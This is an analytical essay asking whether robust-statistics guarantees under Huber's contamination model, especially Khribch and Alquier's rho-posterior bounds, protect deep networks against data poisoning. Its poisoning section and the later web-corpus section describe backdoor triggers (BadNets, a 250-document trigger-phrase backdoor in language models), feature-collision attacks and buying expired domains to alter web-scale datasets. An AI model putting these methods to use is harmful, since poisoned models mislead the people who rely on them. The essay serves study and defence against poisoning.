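# Huber contamination bounds and data poisoning: what robust statistics guarantees for deep networks

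## The contamination model, data poisoning and the argument under test

Robust statistics studies estimates that stay useful when part of the data does not come from the source the analyst assumed. Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone plants examples in a model's training data. Statisticians developed the first subject and largely computer-security researchers the second, but both deal with data that is mostly sound except for a small, unidentified share that could be anything. Theorems in robust statistics bound how far that share can move an estimate. It is much less clear whether those theorems protect deep networks, the kind of model behind current image classifiers and chatbots.

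### Huber's model

Peter Huber, a Swiss statistician, set out the standard model in a 1964 paper on estimating a location parameter, meaning the centre of a distribution whose shape is otherwise known. Write P for the clean distribution, Q for an arbitrary one, and ε for the contamination fraction. The data then come from

P* = (1−ε)P + εQ.

In Huber's contamination model, each observation independently comes from P with probability 1−ε and from Q with probability ε. In Huber's paper, P was a normal distribution and Q represented gross errors of measurement or recording. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately valid. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) says the model is still the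 usual way to think about contamination, and that the theory often requires Q to be symmetric. An attacker need not choose a symmetric Q, so the results that matter for poisoning are those that hold for every Q.

Suppose that 90% of the data come from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and 10% from N(8,1). The mean of the mixture is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The median is the point m with half of the probability below it. Almost none of the contamination falls below points near zero, so m approximately satisfies 0.9 × Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below m. This gives Φ(m) = 0.556 and m of about 0.14. If the outliers are centred at 8,000 instead of 8, the mean rises to 800 but the median stays at 0.14, because it depends only on how many observations lie on each side of it.

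The breakdown point quantifies this contrast. It is the largest fraction of observations that an adversary can replace with arbitrary values while the estimate stays bounded. Hampel introduced the concept in 1968, and Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the simpler finite-sample version to work by Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. For the mean, the breakdown point is 0, because changing one observation can move the mean arbitrarily far. For the median, it approaches 1/2 as the sample grows. An MIT lecture note, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), proves that no location estimate that shifts along with the data can reach 1/2. If an adversary can replace half of the sample, the same corrupted data set could have come from data centred on 0 or from data centred on 1,000, and no estimate can be near both.

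According to the lecture note, a statistic confined to a bounded range trivially has breakdown point 1. A classifier's error rate lies between 0 and 1, so by this definition it can never break down, however bad the classifier becomes. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) avoids this problem with a δ-breakdown point, the smallest ε at which contamination can move the estimate by more than a chosen amount δ.

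### The error that more data does not remove

With clean data, a good estimator is consistent, meaning that its estimates get arbitrarily close to the truth as the sample grows. Consistency is impossible under Huber's model with a fixed ε, and Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) give a short proof in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*.

If two clean distributions, P₁ and P₂, are close enough, an adversary can contaminate them so that the two mixtures are identical. The adversary places the contamination where P₂ has more probability than P₁ if the truth is P₁, and does the reverse if the truth is P₂. An analyst with unlimited data would learn the mixture perfectly but could not tell which clean distribution had been contaminated.

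Chen and colleagues state that contamination can make two clean distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1−ε). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. At exactly the threshold, both mixtures have the density (1−ε) × max(p₁, p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the clean distributions. For ε = 0.1 the threshold is 0.111, and two normal distributions with variance 1 are that far apart when their means differ by 0.28. Any estimate must therefore miss one of the two means by at least 0.14. The median moved by the same distance in the example, so no estimator has a smaller worst-case error there than the median.

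Chen and colleagues prove that the best achievable squared error for the mean of a p-dimensional normal distribution is of the order of p/n or ε², whichever is larger, where n is the number of observations. The complexity term, p/n, grows with the number of quantities to estimate and shrinks as data accumulate. The contamination term, ε², does not depend on n. With ten dimensions and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at n = 100,000 (ignoring constants), and beyond that point more data of the same quality do little to reduce the error.

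For normal distributions, the error itself, as opposed to its square, is thus of order ε. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the error grows under weaker assumptions about P. It is of order ε√log(1/ε) if we assume only that P's tails are as light as a normal distribution's, and √ε if we assume only that P has bounded variance. For ε = 0.01 and unit variance, those three errors are roughly 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1. For some estimators, the error also grows with the number of dimensions, d. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can leave an error of order ε√d, which is larger by a factor of a thousand when d is a million. Tukey's median, a point that is central in every direction, keeps the error at order ε in any dimension, but computing it is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

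The unavoidable error comes from the freedom to choose Q. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model quite pessimistic for this reason, and *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) lists narrower models in which consistent estimation becomes possible again. One is mean-shift contamination, in which outliers can differ from the clean data only in their mean. Such restrictions may suit a faulty sensor, but they are hard to justify when someone can write anything they like into a training example.

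### Three ways to measure the distance

A theorem about contamination has to measure error in some distance between distributions, and the choice of distance matters a great deal. Besides total variation, two others recur in this literature. The squared Hellinger distance, H², is half the integral of (√p − √q)², where p and q are the two densities, and lies between 0 and 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the average of log(p/q) over data from P. It has no upper limit and is infinite if P gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under Q.

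When the contamination fraction ε is small, the total variation distance and H² between P* and P are also small, whatever Q is. Total variation is at most ε, and H² is at most 1 − √(1−ε), which is about ε/2 for small ε. The table shows this for the earlier example, where 10% of the data comes from a normal distribution that is moved further and further away.

| Centre of the outliers | Mean | Median | Total variation | H² | KL(P*‖P) |
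|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 320 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 32,000 |

The last column matters because many standard statistical methods minimise it. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the data most probable, which in effect means finding the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data's distribution. Standard Bayesian inference in effect does the same. Khribch and Alquier illustrate the consequence in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026), with an example due to Lucien Birgé. The model is a uniform distribution from 0 to θ. Nearly all the data are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, but a share of 2/n, or two observations on average, falls between 0.1 and 0.9. Setting θ = 0.1 fits very well, with H² below 5/(4n), which is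 0.00125 for a thousand observations. But it gives the stray observations zero probability, so maximum likelihood instead sets θ to the largest value in the sample. The expected H² of that estimate is above 0.38, however large n is.

Hellinger distance H and total variation TV satisfy H² ≤ TV ≤ √2·H, so total variation can be much larger than H². If a theorem guarantees that H² is at most 0.0001, then H is at most 0.01, and the probabilities the two distributions give an event may still differ by as much as 0.014, or 140 times the bound on H². In the normal example, an H² of 0.1 allows means 0.92 apart, while a total variation distance of 0.1 allows only 0.25. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) accordingly finds that the classical robust tests, which are based on Hellinger distance, do not achieve the best possible rate under Huber's model.

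### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker chooses Q deliberately. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines poisoning as an adversarial attack during the training stage. It dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attackers pursue three aims.

One aim of data poisoning is to make the model worse overall, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers trained the filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate e-mails, and the filter then blocked more legitimate mail. This damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, so a developer who checks them will usually notice.

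A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) calls these attacks insidious because overall performance hardly falls. They can succeed even when every poisoned example is correctly labeled. In feature collision, the attacker alters training images so that the network's internal representation of them matches that of the target image. The network then tends to give the target those images' label.

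A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In the first such attack, BadNets (2017), researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Language models can be backdoored too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents in the training data, the models produced gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise.

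These attacks contaminate a far smaller fraction of the data than the 5 or 10% in textbook examples from robust statistics. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. *SAGE* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to. That would be 40,000 images in a set of 400 million.

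### How a network trains

Training a neural network means choosing its parameters, the numerical weights that turn an input into an output. A loss function measures how wrong the output is on each training example, and the training objective is the average loss over all examples. The gradient is the list of slopes of that average, one for each parameter. Computing it over the whole data set is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients into a vector g, and moves the parameters θ to θ − ηg, where η is a small positive step size. It repeats this with new batches, often for hundreds of thousands of steps. Large models usually train with refinements such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, but these also start from the batch's average gradient, which is a sample mean and so has a breakdown point of 0.

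The other complication is that the objective is not convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. Wherever the gradient of such a function is zero, the function is at its minimum, so it does not matter where a descent begins. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Both sums are convex. The non-convex function f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x has two valleys, even though it has only one parameter. A descent in small steps from x = 2 stops near x = 0.96, where f is about 0.29, although f falls to −0.31 near x = −1.04. Both are stationary points, where the gradient is zero, but only the second is the global minimum. For a network with millions of parameters, the point that SGD reaches depends on the random starting values, the order of the examples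 and the step size as well as on the data.

### The argument in four premises

Robust statistics gives some reason for optimism about poisoning, because there are estimators whose error grows only gradually with contamination. One example is the ρ-posterior of Baraud and Birgé, which replaces the likelihood in the Bayesian posterior with bounded comparisons between parameters. Its error bound, in squared Hellinger distance, holds for finite samples and any contaminating distribution Q. If an attacker controls one example in ten thousand, the contamination term in such a bound is tiny, so, on this argument, the attacker can do very little damage to a network. The argument depends on four premises.

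1. A poisoned training set is a case of Huber contamination with a small ε. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, models poisoning in just this way, for attacks on overall performance and for backdoors alike.
2. The bound is small for a model as large as a network. A small ε takes care of the contamination term only. The complexity term grows with the model, and since H² never exceeds 1, a bound above 1 is vacuous: true, but without content.
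3. A small value of the bounded distance excludes the harm the attacker wants. For an attacker who wants lower average accuracy this is plausible. It is less obviously so for one who cares about a single input or a rare trigger.
4. The trained network is the estimator the theorem describes. The theorems cover estimators with a precise mathematical definition, whereas a network's parameters are wherever SGD happened to stop.

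The conclusion follows if all four premises hold. At least one must fail for the language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned, because the backdoor worked at an ε of less than two in a million. This result does not contradict any theorem, but it matters which premise fails because the remedies are very different. If the bound is too loose, a tighter one could repair the argument. If SGD is the wrong estimator, developers could in principle train differently. The problem is harder if the distance stays small while the backdoor works, because then even a perfect bound on that distance would not rule out the backdoor.

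## Robust Bayesian estimators and their finite-sample bounds

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior π, a probability distribution over the parameters θ. It computes the posterior by multiplying the prior weight of each θ by the density that θ gives to each observation in the sample. This makes the method fragile, because a single density of zero rules out θ, however well θ fits the other observations.

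### How one observation can overturn a posterior

In Birgé's uniform example, about six samples out of seven contain at least one stray observation, and the likelihood at θ = 0.1 is then zero even though that value fits well. If the largest stray observation is 0.5, the maximum likelihood estimate is θ = 0.5, and the uniform distribution with that θ is at a squared Hellinger distance of about 0.55 from the distribution of the data.

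The posterior does no better. *Robust Bayes-Like Estimation* (Baraud and Birgé, 2020) gives a version in which the data are uniform from 0 to t₀, except that each of the n observations has a probability of 1/n of landing just above t₀ + 100. At least one does so in more than half of all samples, and the posterior then concentrates just above t₀ + 100. With t₀ = 1, a thousand observations and a prior that falls off as 1/t², 95% of the posterior then lies between about 101.0 and 101.3. Because this wrong posterior is also very narrow, an analyst can't detect the error from its width.

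Densities of zero are an extreme case of a more general problem, which is that the logarithm is unbounded. The difference between the log-likelihoods of two parameters is the sum of the log density ratios of the observations. In the normal model with variance 1, an observation x adds x − 0.5 in favor of a mean of 1 over a mean of 0. If the true mean is 0, a clean observation adds −0.5 on average. An outlier at 8,000 adds 7,999.5, which cancels about 16,000 clean observations.

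### A bounded comparison

Baraud and Birgé replace the logarithm with a function that cannot grow without limit. Let x be the density that θ′ gives to an observation, divided by the density that θ gives to it. Their contrast is

ψ(x) = (√x − 1)/(√x + 1),

with ψ = 1 when x is infinite. It always lies between −1 and 1. It is zero when the two densities are equal, and it changes sign when θ and θ′ trade places. It also equals the hyperbolic tangent of (log x)/4, so 4ψ stays close to the logarithm for moderate ratios and levels off at 4 for large ones.

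| Density ratio x | log x | 4ψ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.99 |
| infinite | infinite | 4 |

On this scale the outlier at 8,000 counts for 4 instead of 7,999.5, and about nine clean observations are enough to cancel it.

The comparison between two parameters is the average of ψ over the sample:

R̂(θ, θ′) = (1/n) Σ ψ(p_θ′(Xᵢ)/p_θ(Xᵢ)).

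A positive value is evidence for θ′ and a negative value is evidence for θ. In Birgé's example, two of a thousand observations are stray. In a comparison of θ = 0.1 with θ′ = 0.9, each stray observation adds 1 to the total, and each of the other 998 adds −0.5 because θ′ spreads its probability over an interval nine times as long. The average is −0.497, which strongly favors θ = 0.1, whereas the log-likelihood ratio is infinite in favor of θ′. Two stray observations can add at most 0.002 to the average, whatever the value of θ′. As a result, no θ′ larger than about 0.1008 can be preferred to θ = 0.1, and a θ′ that close to 0.1 would be just as good an estimate.

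### The ρ-posterior and its supremum

A single comparison says little about θ, since θ may have won only because its rival was poor. Baraud and Birgé therefore score each θ by its worst comparison, the supremum of R̂(θ, θ′) over all competitors θ′. The score is never negative, because θ ties with itself. It is close to zero only if no competitor clearly beats θ. The ρ-posterior gives θ a weight proportional to

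π(θ) × exp(−βn × sup R̂(θ, θ′)),

where β is a positive constant. The natural choice is β = 4, because the ordinary posterior has exactly this form with the log-likelihood ratio in place of 4ψ.

This score is useful because its expected value tracks the squared Hellinger distance. If some competitor exactly matches P*, the distribution that produced the data (contamination included), the expected value of R̂ against that competitor is between 3/8 and 4 times H²(P*, P_θ). A low score is therefore evidence of a small Hellinger distance. The log-likelihood tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead.

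The main theorem of Baraud and Birgé holds for any sample size and any P*. With high probability, nearly all of the ρ-posterior lies within a certain Hellinger distance of P*. That distance is a sum of four parts:

- 15 times the Hellinger distance from P* to a parameter in the model;
- 16 times a quantity that is small if the prior puts enough weight near that parameter;
- 0.62 times a measure of the size of the model;
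- about 1,300 times √((ξ + ξ′ + 2.61)/n), where larger values of ξ and ξ′ give more certainty.

The constants in the bound are large. Even with ξ and ξ′ set to zero, the last part alone falls below 1 only when n passes about 4.5 million. Hellinger distance never exceeds 1, so for smaller samples the theorem describes how the error scales but gives no useful numerical limit on it.

Baraud and Birgé show that when the data are clean and the model and prior meet regularity conditions, the Hellinger distance between the ρ-posterior and the ordinary posterior shrinks to zero at a rate of n^(−1/4)(log n)^(3/4). An analyst with a large, clean sample would therefore lose little by using the ρ-posterior, since both give nearly the same answer.

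The ρ-posterior was difficult to compute. Bayesian software usually explores a posterior by proposing one θ after another and evaluating the weight of each. For the ρ-posterior, each evaluation requires searching the whole parameter space for the strongest competitor. With ten parameters and a grid of 100 values for each, that is 10²⁰ comparisons for a single θ. A gradient search may find only a local maximum, which makes θ look better than it is. Khribch and Alquier write that the ρ-posterior was purely theoretical before their work, because neither random sampling nor standard approximations could handle the supremum over competitors.

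### Replacing the worst case with a softmax

The ρ̃-posterior of Khribch and Alquier keeps the bounded contrast but replaces the supremum with a softmax, a smooth average that gives most of the weight to the strongest competitors:

Λ(θ) = (1/λ) × log ∫ exp(λR̂(θ, θ′)) π(dθ′).

The parameter λ controls how closely the softmax follows the maximum. Suppose there are three competitors with equal prior weight and comparisons of −0.5, 0 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the softmax is −0.10, close to the plain average of −0.13. With λ = 125, it is 0.09, close to the maximum of 0.1.

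Λ(θ) then plays the part of a loss. The ρ̃-posterior is the distribution ρ over parameters that minimises

(average of Λ(θ) under ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ.

The average favours parameters that no competitor clearly beats, and the Kullback–Leibler term penalises distributions far from the prior. The solution is a Gibbs posterior, with weights proportional to π(θ) × exp(−λΛ(θ)). The ordinary Bayesian posterior is also a Gibbs posterior, with the average negative log-likelihood as the loss and λ = n.

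Khribch and Alquier set λ = n/8. Their proof works only if λ is below about 0.16n, because a larger λ lets random fluctuations in R̂ outweigh the signal. Choosing such a small λ widens the posterior. Since 4ψ approximates the logarithm, λ = 4n would match ordinary Bayes most closely, and n/8 gives the data 1/32 of that weight.

### The main bound

Let θ₀ be the best parameter in the model, the one that minimises H²(P*, P_θ). For independent observations from P*, Khribch and Alquier prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

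E H²(P*, P_θ) ≤ 104 H²(P*, P_θ₀) + (384d/n) × log(13ecn/(48d)) + 192 log(1/δ)/n,

where E is the average over θ drawn from the ρ̃-posterior and e is 2.718. The bound holds once n is large enough relative to d.

The contamination term is 104 H²(P*, P_θ₀). If the clean distribution P belongs to the model, then P_θ₀ is at least as close to P* as P is, so H²(P*, P_θ₀) is at most about ε/2 and the term is at most about 52ε, wherever the contaminating distribution Q puts its outliers. This limit exceeds 1 once ε passes about 1.9%, which makes the whole bound vacuous. At ε = 10%, the limit is about 5.3.

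The complexity term contains d, the Catoni dimension. For small r, Khribch and Alquier require the prior to give a probability of at least (r/c)^d to the parameters whose squared Hellinger distance, H², is within r of the best. For a normal mean, H² is roughly one eighth of the squared difference between the means. The parameters within r of the best therefore fill an interval whose length is proportional to √r, which gives d = 1/2. By the same reasoning, a well-behaved model with p parameters has d = p/2, which suggests that the complexity term will be large for a network with millions of parameters.

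The last term grows as the required confidence increases. With δ = 0.05, the bound holds with probability at least 90%, and log(1/δ) is about 3.

For the one-parameter normal model with prior N(0,4), c is about 1. The table gives the three terms for ε = 0.1% and δ = 0.05.

| n | Contamination | Complexity | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
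| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.06 |

Even for one parameter, the bound is vacuous at 200 observations, and at a million it consists almost entirely of the contamination term. A squared Hellinger distance of that size still allows an error of about 0.7 in the mean, whereas the error that no estimator can avoid at ε = 0.1% is only about 0.001. Part of the gap comes from the constant 104, and the rest arises because a bound of order ε on H² only limits the error in the mean to order √ε. For mixtures of normal distributions, *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) works in the opposite direction, converting an estimator's total variation guarantee into a Hellinger bound.

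The bound is also on the distance to the contaminated distribution P*, not to the clean P. The difference is minor for small ε, because the triangle inequality implies that the expected squared distance to P is at most twice the bound plus about ε.

Khribch and Alquier extend their general result to observations that are independent but have different distributions, which suits poisoning better in one respect. If exactly 1% of the examples come from an attacker and the rest come from P, the squared Hellinger distance to P, averaged over examples, is at most 0.01. However, the extension still requires independence, which an attacker violates by reading the clean data before writing the poison.

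### Where the constants come from

The proof begins with a single pair, θ and θ′. The comparison R̂(θ, θ′) is an average of n independent numbers between −1 and 1, so Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on sums of bounded variables, bounds the probability that it deviates far from its expected value. This step requires ψ to be bounded, because with an unbounded logarithm a single contaminated observation could make the bound fail.

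A bound for one pair is not enough, because the posterior depends on the data and could concentrate on parameters where the average is misleading. Khribch and Alquier therefore use a PAC-Bayesian argument. They average the exponential form of the inequality over the prior π and then apply Donsker and Varadhan's identity. The resulting bound holds simultaneously for every distribution ρ over parameters, with an added term of KL(ρ‖π)/λ. This term is small when the posterior stays near the prior and large when it concentrates on a tiny region.

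The next step converts comparisons into distances. The expected comparison is at least 3/8 times the squared distance for θ, minus 4 times the squared distance for θ′. At λ = n/8, random variation in R̂ reduces the 3/8 by about 0.289, leaving 0.086, slightly more than 1/12. Dividing by 1/12 multiplies the other side by 12, which explains most of the size of the constants 104 (12 × 26/3), 384 (12 × 32) and 192 (12 × 16).

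The last step is to choose a distribution ρ to put into the bound. Khribch and Alquier use the prior restricted to parameters within r of the best one. This adds r to the error and gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most d × log(c/r). A smaller r reduces the added error but increases the bound on the divergence. The best compromise, r = 48d/(13n), produces the logarithm in the complexity term. The argument never uses the shape of Q, which affects the bound only through H²(P*, P_θ₀).

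### The version that can be computed

The softmax still contains an integral over the whole parameter space. To avoid it, Khribch and Alquier use a variational approximation, which restricts the search to a convenient family of distributions, such as normal distributions. The method then optimizes two of these distributions against each other. One represents the estimate and is adjusted to reduce the average comparison, while the other represents the competitors and is adjusted to increase it. A Kullback–Leibler term penalizes each distribution for departing from the prior. For certain simple models, they also prove that a gradient method approaches a stationary point of this optimization problem.

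Their Theorem 4 shows that the approximation keeps the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

E H²(P*, P_θ) ≤ min over ρ in the family of {104 E_ρ H²(P*, P_θ) + (384/n) KL(ρ‖π)} + 192 log(1/δ)/n,

where E on the left is now an average over the variational posterior, and E_ρ is an average over ρ. (They state it with both sides divided by 12.) The family has to contain a distribution that fits P* well without being too far from the prior. If it does not, the bound grows accordingly.

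Khribch and Alquier follow this theorem with a corollary that looks much better. It bounds the error by

(384 d log n + 104)/n + 192 log(1/δ)/n,

which has no contamination term and goes to zero as n grows. That would contradict the impossibility result for Huber's model if it applied to contaminated data in general. It does not, because it assumes that the family contains a distribution with an average H² to P* of at most 1/n. Under contamination with well-separated outliers, the smallest H² is about ε/2, so the assumption fails once the sample contains more than about two contaminated observations on average. With 10,000 observations and ε = 1%, H² is about 0.005, which is 50 times too large.

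Theorem 4 is therefore the result to use for poisoned data. If the family contains a distribution whose average H² is within 1/n of the best possible, and whose divergence from the prior is at most d log n, Theorem 4 gives the corollary's rate plus a contamination term, 104 H²(P*, P_θ₀), which is the same size as in the main bound.

One difference remains between this theorem and the software. In the theorem, the competitors can vary with θ, while the algorithm fits a single distribution of competitors for all θ. Khribch and Alquier bound the difference, but only for models with a bounded log-density gradient, which excludes the normal model with unbounded data.

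### Experiments with fixed contaminants

Khribch and Alquier first tested the variational ρ̃-posterior on three one-parameter models, using data sets of 200 observations. They set ε to 0, 5, 8 and 10% and ran each setting 1,000 times. In the normal model, the clean data came from N(0,1) and the contaminants from N(8,1). The Poisson model used means of 3 for clean data and 30 for contaminants, and the uniform model used the intervals [0,1] and [101,102]. The ρ̃-posterior stayed stable in all three models, while the errors of maximum likelihood and ordinary Bayes rose quickly with ε. The difference was largest in the uniform model, where one outlier moves the maximum likelihood estimate from 1 to about 102. These comparisons are undemanding, since the median would also have done well in the normal model and takes almost no compute.

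The regression experiments are harder. In one, the task was to recover a smooth curve, the sum of a sine and a cosine, from 200 noisy points with 13 features. The contaminated noise came from a two-sided Pareto distribution with infinite variance and a minimum absolute value of 6. Another used 100 observations of ten correlated features, only five of which mattered, and its contaminated noise had heavier tails and a minimum absolute value of 10.

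| Experiment | ρ̃-posterior, risk at ε = 10% | Least squares, risk at ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve, n = 200 | 0.14 | over 2 |
| Correlated features, n = 100 | below 4 | over 150 |

In the smooth-curve experiment, the ρ̃-posterior had a risk of 0.07 on clean data, and contamination doubled it. Least squares had a risk near zero on clean data, slightly better than the ρ̃-posterior, but it did far worse on contaminated data.

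Khribch and Alquier also tested the ρ̃-posterior on two real data sets, Ames Housing (2,930 house sales with 79 features) and Abalone (4,177 shellfish with 8 features). They shifted a random 10% of the training labels up or down by 15 times the median absolute deviation, a robust measure of spread, and left the test data clean. Over 1,000 trials, the ρ̃-posterior's test errors were about as concentrated as those of Huber regression, which penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. Huber regression is much older and simpler, so these results show no practical advantage for the newer method.

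Khribch and Alquier conclude that their experiments confirm the robustness in their theorems extends to practice. However, the theorems' bound is vacuous at ε = 10%. The single-parameter and smooth-curve experiments also used λ = 0.5n, well above the limit of about 0.16n that the proof needs. The contaminants were fixed in advance, whereas an attacker would choose them to defeat the estimator.

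## Whether a poisoned training set fits the contamination model

Premise 1 treats a poisoned training set as a sample from (1−ε)P + εQ. In Huber's model, the attacker fixes Q before sampling begins, and all observations are independent. But real attackers can often read the data they corrupt, and some can overwrite existing data as well as add new data.

### What the attacker sees and changes

Four adversaries recur in the literature.

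| Adversary | What they know | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's | The clean distribution | Each observation comes from a fixed Q with probability ε |
| Oblivious | The clean distribution | They move the data's distribution by up to ε in total variation |
| Adaptive additive | The clean sample itself | They add points until these make up a fraction ε |
| Strong contamination | The clean sample itself | They replace a fraction ε of the points |

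Huber's adversary is a special case of the oblivious adversary, who can also remove some clean data. A spammer who posts the same comment on thousands of websites, without knowing which pages a developer will collect, is close to Huber's adversary. Someone who buys an expired domain that an image dataset still links to is closer to the strong contamination adversary, because they can read the dataset's public index and replace the original image.

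The guarantee for the ρ̃-posterior extends to strong contamination, where an attacker reads a clean sample and replaces a fraction ε of it. Each observation contributes a number between −1 and 1 to the average R̂(θ, θ′), so the attacker can move that average by at most 2ε, for all pairs of parameters at once. The softmax Λ(θ) then also moves by at most 2ε, and the posterior computed from the corrupted data comes within 4ε of minimising the objective for the clean data. The PAC-Bayesian bound of Khribch and Alquier holds for every distribution over parameters, so it applies to this posterior, with the 4ε multiplied by 12. If the model contains P, strong contamination therefore adds at most 48ε to the bound on the squared Hellinger distance from P. The increase under Huber's model was about 52ε, so this bound is no worse when the attacker can read the data first.

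Other estimators can be much more sensitive to what the attacker knows. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that tosses a fair coin many times and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses, an adversary who sees the results can force acceptance by changing at most 50 of them, or 0.5%. An oblivious adversary with the same 0.5% limit can only bias the coin slightly, so the probability of acceptance stays near 1%.

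Blanc and colleagues prove that no such gap exists for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. For additive contamination, they also show how to protect any algorithm by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on a random part of it. The adversary does not know which points the algorithm will use, so tailoring the poison to the whole sample helps much less. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) extends this to all standard types of corruption, including strong contamination.

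If the original algorithm needs n observations, Blanc and Valiant's theorem requires on the order of n⁴(ln k)²/τ⁴, where k is the number of values an attacker can give an observation and τ is the tolerated difference in the probability of any outcome. For documents of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, ln k is about 11,500. With n = 1,000 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 10²⁴ documents, far more than the web contains. The theorem therefore settles a question of principle but doesn't provide a practical way to train on web text.

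Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. An analyst can estimate how many equally likely values a distribution has by counting repeats in the sample. With a million possible values, a few thousand observations are roughly enough against an oblivious adversary who deletes data. An adversary who sees the sample can delete the few repeats, so the analyst needs something like a million observations. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a more extreme case, in which a finite amount of data is enough against Huber's adversary but no amount is enough against an adaptive additive adversary. Their example needs observations with infinitely many possible values, and they call it somewhat contrived.

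### Web text has no single clean distribution

P can be the distribution of a page picked at random from all honest pages, so a web corpus's mix of recipes, court rulings, source code and forum posts is not an obstacle in itself. But the contamination model also assumes that the honest pages are independent draws from P, and they are not. News sites reprint the same agency story, and thousands of pages on one website may share an author or a template.

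The extended bound of Khribch and Alquier solves part of the problem by letting each document have its own distribution. But one parameter still has to fit all the honest documents reasonably well, and any misfit enters the same term as the poison, with the same factor of 104. If the best parameter has an average squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 from the honest documents, this term is 1.04 and the bound is vacuous even with no poisoned documents.

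*Robust Nonparametric Regression Based on Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, 2023) reduces this problem by modelling only the distribution of the label given the input. The inputs can come from entirely different distributions, as long as this conditional distribution is close to the model in total variation, averaged over observations. A language model's task is similar, since it predicts the next token from the text before it. However, the paper assumes that the input-label pairs are independent, and successive predictions within a document are not, because the token being predicted becomes part of the next input.

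Independence matters because the proofs rely on random errors cancelling. If every document appeared in ten near-identical copies, a million documents would carry about as much information as 100,000, and the complexity and confidence terms would be about ten times larger than the formula gives. In the 48ε argument, the poison can depend on anything, but the clean documents must still be independent of one another.

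One remedy is to treat each website as one observation, assuming that different sites are roughly independent. This can make ε much larger. Suppose a corpus has a million sites with a thousand pages each, and an attacker plants one comment on each of 250 sites. The attacker has altered 0.000025% of the pages but 0.025% of the sites.

### What ε counts

An attacker controls the number of poisoned documents but not their share of the training set, so ε depends on how much other data the developer collects. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. These were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters, and about a twentieth of that share for a model with 13 billion. The contamination term shrinks by the same factor, even though the attacker contributes the same 250 documents. The experiments suggest that larger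 models don't take more documents to poison, so a smaller contamination term doesn't show that the larger model is safer.

Contamination can also be counted in gradient steps. If a fraction ε of the documents is poisoned and each batch contains B documents, the share of batches with at least one poisoned document is 1 − (1−ε)^B, or about Bε when Bε is small. With one poisoned document in a million and batches of 1,000, about 0.1% of the steps include a poisoned document. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they packed more of them into each batch. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data for the attack to work, but leave this for further study.

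In the theorems, ε is a share of independent observations. Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so the document is the smallest plausible unit to count. For many corpora even the document is too small, because documents also depend on one another.

### How much of a web corpus an outsider can alter

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates the cost of the expired-domain attack. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60, or at least 0.05% of one and 0.10% of the other for $1,000. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

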